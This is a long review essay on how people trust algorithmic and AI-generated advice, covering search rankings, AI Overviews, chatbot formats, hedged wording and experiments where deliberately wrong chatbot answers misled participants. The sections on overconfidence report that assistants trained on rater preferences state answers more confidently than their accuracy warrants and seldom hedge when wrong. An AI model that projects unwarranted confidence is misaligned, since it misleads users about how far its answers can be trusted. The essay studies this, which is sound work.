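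This seems to be because people forgive human errors more readily. Watching the model lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one. Participants also expected far too much of the model. In the largest airline study, those with no experience of the task expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly.

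Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half thought it came from other people and half thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

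weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, 20 below the advice, and then moved up to 149 would have given the advice a weight of 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. That was the average when the advice came from people. When it came from an algorithm, the average was 45%, equivalent to moving up to 152. People also gave more weight to the algorithm when they forecast how songs would do in the charts (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected people to favour the human advice.

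The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the algorithm appreciation experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In the aversion studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. To check this, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model. A smaller majority, 66%, chose it over their own judgement, so some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is confidence in oneself.

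Experts were less open than other people to advice of any kind. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and they forecast less accurately than ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice.

The aversion studies gave people the true answer after every forecast. Shoppers rarely get such feedback, so someone who asks an assistant which headphones to buy is more like the participants who saw no results.

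But an algorithm doesn't always lose trust when people learn about its record. An earlier study concluded that patients prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed its data and found that this was true only when the two performed equally well. When patients knew that the AI was better, they clearly preferred it. This may be because people accept a stated success rate more easily than a series of individual mistakes. People's initial preferences may also be fairly weak. *In Praise of Computation*, a later study, found that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, and that many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

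### Practical products and pleasures

Whether people prefer a machine's advice also depends on the kind of question. The press release *When consumers trust AI recommendations—or resist them* (2020) describes experiments by Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian with more than 3,000 participants. More people chose the AI's recommendation when told to consider only a product's practical qualities, and more chose the human's when told to consider only the pleasure of using it. In one study, people imagined buying a winter coat. The more they cared about features such as breathability, the more they wanted an AI's help, while those who cared more about how the fabric felt tended to prefer a person's help.

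Longoni and Cian attribute this to a common belief that AI is better at assessing function and worse at assessing experience. The song and romance results are compatible with this explanation even though they concern taste, because participants were predicting other people's tastes, which is a question of fact, and didn't have to trust an algorithm about what they themselves would enjoy. Longoni and Cian also found that people who wanted advice matched to their own unique preferences resisted AI even for practical products.

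*Influence of human versus AI recommenders* also found, in three experiments, that human recommenders were more persuasive for pleasurable products, but for practical ones the two did about equally well. The paper explains that shoppers imagine what a human recommender thought and felt about a product, which helps them picture using it themselves, but don't do this with a machine that seems to have no mind. When the researchers made the AI recommender seem more human, it became more persuasive for pleasurable products. This suggests that resistance to AI recommendations for such products may be weaker with chatbot assistants, which write in the first person and can describe a perfume as warmly as a human reviewer.

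### Trust in the top result

Search engines gave advice less obviously, by ranking links. *In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) used eye-tracking to test whether people chose the top links because they were the best or because they were at the top. About two dozen students searched for answers to ten questions on what looked like ordinary Google pages. The researchers had swapped the first two results for some students and reversed all ten for others.

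The students kept favouring high positions even when the summaries there were less relevant. In a related paper by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), the average clicked link was in position 2.66 when the results were in their normal order. If students had kept choosing the same links after the order was reversed, the average would have been about 8.3 (11 − 2.66), but it was only 4.03. They looked more carefully at the reversed pages but found the right answer less often.

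Following the ranking was sensible, because Google usually put better pages higher. But the ranking, like fluency, was only as reliable a cue as whoever controlled it. The experiment was small and used only students from one university, but it tested how people searched rather than their opinions about search engines.

### Search order and votes

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change political preferences. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In the first four, Americans had up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 results to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew. Everyone could open the same pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate ranked first,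 some saw pages favouring the other first, and some saw a mixture. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with real voters and real candidates.

People moved towards the candidate that the ranking favoured. Epstein and Robertson reported shifts of 20% or more, and 37% in their large American experiment. Few participants noticed the slant. In one experiment where the researchers hid it by placing one result for the rival near the top, no participants noticed it.

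These percentages need care because they are the rise in a candidate's support divided by the number of voters who already supported that candidate. The share moved is the same rise divided by the number who did not. In a two-way race that starts level, the measures agree, so a rise from 50 voters in 100 to 60 is 20% by either. They can differ when there are three candidates, as in the Indian experiment. If one candidate rises from 30 voters in 100 to 36, for example, the researchers' measure still gives 20% (6 ÷ 30), but the share moved is only about 9% (6 ÷ 70).

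The computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised the headline figures in 2017 for making the effect look larger than it was. Amit Singhal, then head of search at Google, responded to the original claims in 2015 by saying the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate users, which doesn't address what a ranking could do. A more serious limit is that most participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, had no other source of information and stated their preference straight after reading. Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the campaigns, so the experiments can't show how many votes a slanted ranking would change.

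The basic effect held up in a larger test. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people from 39 countries and found a shift of 39%. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 14%. The shift disappeared only when the results alternated between the two candidates.

### Advertisements that look like articles

Search engines and news sites also carried advertising, and by the 2010s much of it no longer looked like advertising. Native advertising is paid content made to look like the content around it, such as a sponsored article with the headline and layout of a news story. A label usually marks it as paid, so its fairness depends on whether readers notice and understand the label.

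In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a sponsored news article and varied the wording and position of its label. Only 17 (7%) recognised the article as advertising. Participants recognised it more often when the label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase such as "presented by". They also did so more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page.

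A second experiment tracked the eyes of 60 people to find out whether readers were simply overlooking the label. When the label was at the top, where publishers often put it, 40% looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. If the groups were equal in size, about 38 of the 60 saw a label, but only 11 recognised the article as an advertisement, so many must have looked at the label without realising what it meant.

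Readers who did recognise the advertising generally thought less of the article. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, a long-standing marketing theory that people start to resist a message once they realise someone is trying to persuade them. Advertisers therefore have a reason to prefer labels that technically disclose the payment but don't change how people read.

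## 2022 to 2026: is one written answer believed more than a page of links?

When a search ranking is slanted, a reader can still find the other side's pages by scrolling down. The AI assistants that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 usually give a single answer instead of a list of links. Researchers have since tested whether people believe such an answer more readily than the links, and their results seem to conflict.

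### What merging removes and adds

As the car-shopping comparison showed, merging sources into one answer hides any disagreement between them and takes away the reader's choice of whom to trust. It also puts everything in one even style, so a well-supported statement and a doubtful one look alike. A finished paragraph seems complete, while a list of links obviously leaves more to read. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who could use both chat and ordinary search often trusted the chat too much, because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

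In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025. They compared ordinary results with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google puts above its links. The summaries contained less varied information in every category of query. They also linked less often to little-visited websites and more often to sources with low credibility ratings. In the United States, the share of these queries that produced an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%, but for shopping queries worldwide it was only 13% in 2025.

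The written answer also draws on largely different websites from the results page. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites that ChatGPT's search tool cited most with the 100 that appeared most in Google's results, and found that only about a quarter were on both lists.

Footnotes let readers check the sources, but few people click them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. Overviews may appear mostly for simple questions that need no click, so these figures don't prove that the overviews kept people from clicking.

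*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this. Agarwal and Sen explain in ProMarket that they recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which removed Google's AI overviews for some users and left them in place for others, and followed everyone for two weeks. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and did not improve people's experience of searching. Clicks on sponsored results stayed the same.

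Fewer clicks show that people stop at the answer, but not that they believe it more than they would have believed the pages. To test belief, researchers usually keep the words the same and change how they present them. This makes the comparison fair, but because both groups read the same paragraph, it misses the most important effect of merging pages into one answer, which is that readers no longer see competing sources. Most of these experiments therefore test how an answer is presented, including its conversational format, its prose and the label saying that AI wrote it.

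### The same words in a chat window

An early test of the format found no effect. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, had 606 people read four short texts on uncontroversial topics such as Canada and the Academy Awards. One group saw the texts pictured in a ChatGPT window, another saw them on a Wikipedia page, and a third saw plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups.

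A year later, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reported that the format does matter. Its two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, used questions such as what appendicitis is and what to do if you meet a wolf. Participants either read the answers on an encyclopaedia page, watched a chatbot type them out, or heard a voice assistant speak them, with the same information in each format. Half of the answers contained mistakes, including some that anyone could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it would not notice you.

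People found information more credible when it came from a chatbot or voice assistant than from an encyclopaedia page, largely because they were worse at telling flawed answers from accurate ones. The evidence is stronger for the voice assistant, which had this effect in both experiments, while the chatbot's effect was significant only in the second. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia did not change the results.

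Anderl and colleagues examined whether social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, could explain the chatbot's advantage. In the first experiment, social presence averaged 3.7 on a 7-point scale for the typing chatbot and 2.5 for the encyclopaedia page, and people who felt it more strongly also found the answers more credible. Ease of reading can't explain the advantage, because people found the chatbot's answers no easier to understand than the encyclopaedia's.

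But the researchers did not vary social presence separately, and they asked about it only after participants had rated the answers. Some participants may have sensed an intelligent being because the answers had impressed them. The credibility gap between the formats also barely shrank when the researchers controlled for social presence and the other reactions they measured, although opposing effects may have cancelled out.

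Participants only watched or listened, and could not ask the chatbot anything. Anderl and colleagues expect real conversations to have a stronger effect, since they should increase social presence. A real conversation also lets a doubtful user question the answer, but few people seem to do so. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study in which everyone chatted with a bot and almost nobody challenged it or asked for evidence.

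Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern with medical claims. They showed 405 people screenshots of two true claims, such as that vitamin C does not prevent infections, and two false ones, such as that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The claims appeared as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. These are the average credibility ratings, from 1 to 5:

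| Format | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

For true and false claims combined, the chatbot did not score significantly higher than the article. The format made no difference to true claims, but false ones scored about 0.4 points higher in the ChatGPT conversation than in the article, and almost 0.7 points higher in the forum. False claims can therefore gain credibility in this way without any AI. It is unclear which features mattered, because the forum post came from a username that hinted at health expertise and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. The false claims stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every format, so people doubted them less but did not generally believe them. Frequent users of AI rated the chatbot's claims much as everyone else did.

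Huschens and colleagues may have found no effect because their texts contained no major errors. In both later studies, the format mattered mainly for false information. Their use of still pictures is a less likely reason, because Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used them too.

### Does polished prose persuade by itself?

Huschens and colleagues also varied the source of the texts. Each person read two texts from Wikipedia and two of about the same length from ChatGPT, and either kind could appear in any of the three layouts. People read ChatGPT's texts about 5% faster and found them clearer and slightly more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy.

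If easy reading reliably increased belief, as the fluency account suggests, ChatGPT's texts should have gained some trust as well. But both kinds of text already scored above 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness, which left little room for an increase.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that readers still treat fluent writing as a sign of truth, although AI can now produce it for any claim. They wrote true and fabricated summaries in the same scholarly style. One fabrication described silk-making under an invented Chinese dynasty. Each of 81 participants rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), and one of the three had no label or other signal. Among these unlabelled summaries, fabricated ones averaged 6.28 and true ones 5.78, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

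People may still be able to tell the two apart, because the comparison was small. Each participant rated only one unlabelled text, so if the three groups in the experiment were equal in size, there were 54 ratings of fabrications and 27 of true texts. The 95% confidence interval, calculated back from the p-value, runs from fabrications scoring about 1.7 points higher to true texts scoring about 0.7 points higher. A comparison this small would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation, roughly 1.2 points here, nearly half the time.

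The choice of topics is a further problem. The unlabelled fabrications were about silk and matcha, while the unlabelled true text was about quantum computing, which readers may have felt less able to judge. Other participants saw texts on the same topics with a "Made with AI" label:

| Topic | No label | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Silk and matcha | 6.28 (false) | 6.70 (true) |
| Quantum computing | 5.78 (true) | 5.04 (false) |

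The quantum computing texts scored lower in both columns, although one was true and the other false. Readers' caution about the topic could therefore have hidden some ability to tell true texts from false ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not fully separate topic from the other factors.

Some participants said they judged the texts by how well written they were, so the proposed mechanism is plausible. But every text in the experiment was polished. Testing whether the polish made people believe the fabrications would require a clumsily written version of the same claims.

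### The effect of saying that AI wrote it

The largest of these experiments mainly tested the effect of labeling an answer as AI-written. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024 and showed them answers to nine questions on public issues, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers all came from Google's AI Overviews. One group was told that generative AI had written them. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet, the boxed extract that Google sometimes shows above its links, and was told that AI had not written it. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, which Li and Aral averaged into a 7-point trust score.

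Li and Aral call the snippet group "traditional search", but both groups read one finished answer rather than a page of links. The comparison therefore shows the effect of believing that AI wrote the answer, combined with any effect of the layout.

Average trust was only 0.043 points lower with the AI label, a difference that was just significant on the standard test. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times. About 27% of the reshuffles produced a difference at least that large, so it could easily be chance. The label had a clearer effect on willingness to share the answer with a friend, which fell by 0.141 points, and this drop passed the same check.

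Surveys suggest much stronger distrust. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports a 2026 YouGov survey in which trust in AI search was more than 40 points lower than trust in search engines. Anderl and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own experiments, where participants rated online encyclopaedias the most trustworthy source in general but found specific information more credible when it came from a chatbot or voice assistant.

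The AI label and the conversational format therefore seem to have opposite effects on trust. Hearing that AI wrote an answer makes people slightly warier of it, while seeing the answer as part of a conversation makes them less likely to doubt it when it is false. The ChatGPT screenshots in the health experiment had both the label and the format, which may be why they did not raise credibility overall. The evidence for an effect on trust is weakest for the prose itself, since people find AI writing clearer but have not consistently trusted it more.

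### Citations, user ratings and coloured highlights

Li and Aral gave other groups the same AI-labelled answers with one feature added. References raised trust by 0.091 points, and faulty references raised it about as much as valid ones. To make the faulty versions, they replaced one reference in each answer with a broken or irrelevant link. They didn't need to alter one of Google's answers, because it already cited an article about fighting deflation in response to a question about fighting inflation.

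People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad links. The answers with bad links also kept their other references. The experiment therefore shows that references reassure people whether or not they are valid, not that people trust a source they know to be fake. The effect was strongest among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology.

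Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit, checked by clinicians, in which even a top system's sources failed to support about 30% of its individual claims. Newer models may do better, but readers can't tell whether a claim is supported unless they open the links.

Another group saw a line giving the percentage of users who had found the information helpful. Li and Aral drew these percentages at random, so they were unrelated to the quality of the answer. Trust was 0.213 points higher when the percentage was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%. On average, adding a percentage made almost no difference to trust. These two results imply that high percentages raised trust by roughly 0.1 points compared with showing none, and that low ones lowered it by about as much.

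Highlighting parts of the answer in colour lowered trust by 0.157 points. Li and Aral describe the colours as showing the model's confidence, although they themselves chose the passages by checking the evidence. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content online, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. They trusted answers with only orange highlighting 0.338 points less than answers with both colours, so the orange-only answers probably account for most of the overall drop.

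Lower trust can be a good result, but trust ratings alone don't show whether people's doubt is useful or needless. When Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in their car-shopping tool according to the model's confidence, people caught many more of the model's errors and made more accurate decisions. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer, which could mean they dismissed it sooner.

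### Why chatbot results seem less biased

How readily people accept a product recommendation also depends on whether they suspect a sales motive. In *Consumer Responses to Generative AI Chatbots Versus Search Engines for Product Evaluation* (2025), 211 students imagined shopping for a laptop. They all saw the same three models with the same prices and pictures, either as search results or as a chatbot's reply with a friendly introduction.

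The students rated the chatbot's results as less biased than the search engine's, with average bias scores of 2.28 and 2.54 out of 5. But they were more inclined to use the search engine again (3.50 against 3.24) and more willing to give it personal and financial information. The study attributes these preferences to the search engine's greater familiarity.

The study uses the persuasion knowledge model to explain the difference in perceived bias. People have learned that search engines sell advertising, so they look for a commercial motive behind the results, but they have less practice doing this with chatbots. The machine heuristic doesn't easily explain the difference, because search engines are machines too.

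The study did not measure suspicion directly, and a gap of about a quarter of a point on a static page is small. If the explanation is right, chatbots should lose this advantage as users get used to advertisements in them. For now, familiarity makes people more comfortable with search engines but also more alert to their commercial side.

### From ratings to decisions

Few experiments have looked at what people do with a synthesised answer. Spatharioti and colleagues come closest to comparing one with a real page of links, because they scored people's decisions about cars. When the tool that answered in prose gave correct information, its users decided about as accurately as people using a search engine, in about half the time. When it gave wrong information, they relied on it too heavily.

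This experiment tested the format, the wording and the missing sources together, so it can't show which of them caused the worse results. People using the prose tool had to doubt an answer that looked complete before they would look for the correct figure, which people using the search engine could come across during an ordinary search.

Alessa and colleagues added a test with 70 human readers to their research on AI summaries before presenting it in December 2025. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading AI summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

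That is a very large difference, but nobody spent any money. The summaries also differed from the reviews in content. If a summary left out a reviewer's complaints, readers may have wanted the product because they had read fewer criticisms of it, rather than because they trusted the AI's writing more. Either way, the summary affects shoppers who read nothing else.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third group of experiments, in which participants read about a topic in AI summaries or through ordinary web search and then wrote advice on it. Those who had used the summaries felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original.

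Anderl and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in how much mental effort people reported across the three formats. But their participants received the same ready-made answer in every format, so none of them had to choose between sources or work out why two pages disagreed. People who search the web have to do some of that work themselves, which may be why they had more to say afterward.

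## 2023 to 2026: confident and agreeable wording, and acceptance of wrong answers

Researchers have changed the wording of answers as well as the format, for instance by adding "I'm not sure" or by making an answer agree with the person asking. Such changes can strongly affect how readily people accept an answer, whether or not it is right.

### How sure the model is and how sure the reader is

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. When a question has a short answer, researchers can measure the model's confidence by comparing the probability it gives its answer with those it gives the alternatives. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities and can judge the model's confidence only from its wording.

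Suppose an assistant names the roomier of two SUVs with a confidence of 60%. The buyer reads a fluent paragraph and feels 85% sure that the answer is right. Then

calibration gap = 85% − 60% = 25 percentage points.

If the model's confidence is accurate, about 60 of every 100 such answers are right, but the buyer expects 85.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) were the first to clearly measure this gap, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read a model's answers with its explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

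The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates matched that share much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The models were also overconfident on those questions, so people would still have been somewhat too trusting even if their estimates had matched the models' confidence.

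People also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the models' own confidence to choose would identify the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from the explanations.

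In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with a confidence level ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence closely followed the stated level and also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated confidence level. The longer versions also contained more reasons, so length was not the only difference, but the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

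To find out whether more honest wording would help, the researchers reanalyzed only those results in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The calibration gap was much smaller there, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Honest wording can help people recognize when to doubt an answer, but they still need another source to find the right one.

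### Why models seldom sound unsure

People accept wrong answers partly because they take a plain statement as a confident one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point and describes how training contributes. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer the answer that sounds confident, whether or not it is correct.

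Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant affects six openly available models of modest size. The training made the models more accurate, but it raised the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Putting the question in chat form added nearly 3 more points.

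The researchers then showed each model identical answers, sometimes as its own reply and sometimes as something the user had written, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's "own" answers, depending on how it was measured. Asking an assistant whether it is sure of what it just wrote is therefore the way of asking that produces the most overconfidence. No human readers took part in these tests.

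Models sometimes hedge without prompting, but not reliably when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a vital detail missing. One question was which tribe Geronimo led, and the incomplete version replaced his name with "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions. They guessed at the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions.

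About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but an error rate of 40% means that the absence of a hedge is little reassurance. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

People interpret even a well-placed hedge differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI seemed to be when it used various phrases. People answered with ranges, which were about 23 percentage points wide on average in English. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than most of the others did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. The researchers also found that models' internal probabilities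 matched their accuracy better than their hedges did, and that the percentages the models stated when asked matched it least well.

### What hedging does to reliance

Small changes in phrasing can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Opening phrase | Share relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
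| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures come in steps of four points, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained that way.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI hedged, people were less likely to accept its wrong answers, and their own answers were more accurate. First-person hedges, like the one in the title, worked best.

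These benefits depend on putting the hedge in the right place. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a task that people did with an AI partner. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When they instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 31% of the hedges landed on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns fell less, and that drop could have been chance. Acceptance of the unhedged wrong turns rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, possibly because people took the missing hedge as a sign that the AI was sure.

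*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. The reason may be similar, in that the unmarked words then looked safe. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting, by contrast, had lowered trust. In the 2026 study, marking the uncertainty of the whole answer did not raise agreement, and it made people less confident in their own final answers.

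An assistant can also say nothing when it has little to offer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision in a series with one that skipped some. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice from the selective AI, while people who didn't tended to accept less. The researchers chose the skipped decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so the extra acceptance was not due to better advice.

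### Puzzles with a chatbot that is often wrong

The experiments on hedging show that people respond when an answer expresses doubt. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people respond to wrong answers that sound confident. They collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people in three preregistered experiments.

Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle and ask whatever they liked before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases.

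In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. That is a rise of about 25 percentage points and a fall of about 14, though Shaw and Nave's summary gives the fall as 15. These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

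Shaw and Nave also report that participants followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time in this experiment and 73.2% across all three experiments. These percentages count only cases in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. Of every 100 puzzles in this experiment for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, people opened the chat on about 53 and followed the wrong advice on about 42.

Some of those 42 errors would have happened without the chatbot. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having followed it. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, the whole 14-point fall came from the 53% of cases in which they opened it. Wrong advice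 therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of the cases in which people saw it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, rose only from about 46% to 51%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers, but nobody had told them which answers were wrong.

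### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, they answered 33% of puzzles correctly, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. But when they opened the chat and its advice was wrong, they followed it about as often as people without the timer did (72% against 75%). The time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer more than it increased their deference to the chatbot. Under time pressure, regular users of the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

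In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

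The share of puzzles solved shows how much of the problem remained:

| Third experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Money and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, generally did better when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, though, people who enjoyed thinking hard tended to open the chat less often, and were not reliably more likely to reject its advice once they had opened it. In the later experiments, people who opened the chat no more than once performed much like people without it. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching someone to distrust AI would improve their answers.

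### Surrender or sensible trust?

Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own judgement. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own thinking. But they recorded people's answers, not how carefully people considered them. They counted every case of following wrong advice as surrender, even if the person had thought hard and reached the same wrong answer.

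A simpler explanation is that people trust a tool that is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible, and their results partly support this explanation. In the first experiment, someone who copied the chatbot every time would have scored about 50%, slightly better than people working alone. Even in the third experiment, people who received money and feedback did almost as well with access to the chatbot as without it, solving 63% of the puzzles compared with 64%. They also rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, which required some scrutiny.

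Trust in a reliable tool explains less well why people with feedback, who could see the chatbot failing, still followed 58% of the wrong advice they saw. Habit or a wish to save effort may have played a part. But people probably opened the chat mostly when they were stuck and had no better answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers used an AI that was almost always wrong, to try to rule out sensible trust as the reason people followed its advice. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared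 automatically, people declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it.

When no money was at stake, people with the AI gave correct answers 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it. So the AI led people to give up answers they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that. The researchers had picked questions that their model got wrong. Several leading assistants often answered most of them correctly, so someone used to those assistants had reason to expect a good answer.

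The payments in the same experiment point to where the mistake lay. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With the AI, they were 73.5% confident on average. At that level of confidence, answering looks worth

0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents.

Given what they believed, they were right to answer. But only 17% of their responses were correct and 2% were refusals, so they lost about 6 cents per question. They lost money because their confidence was unjustified, which is the calibration gap again.

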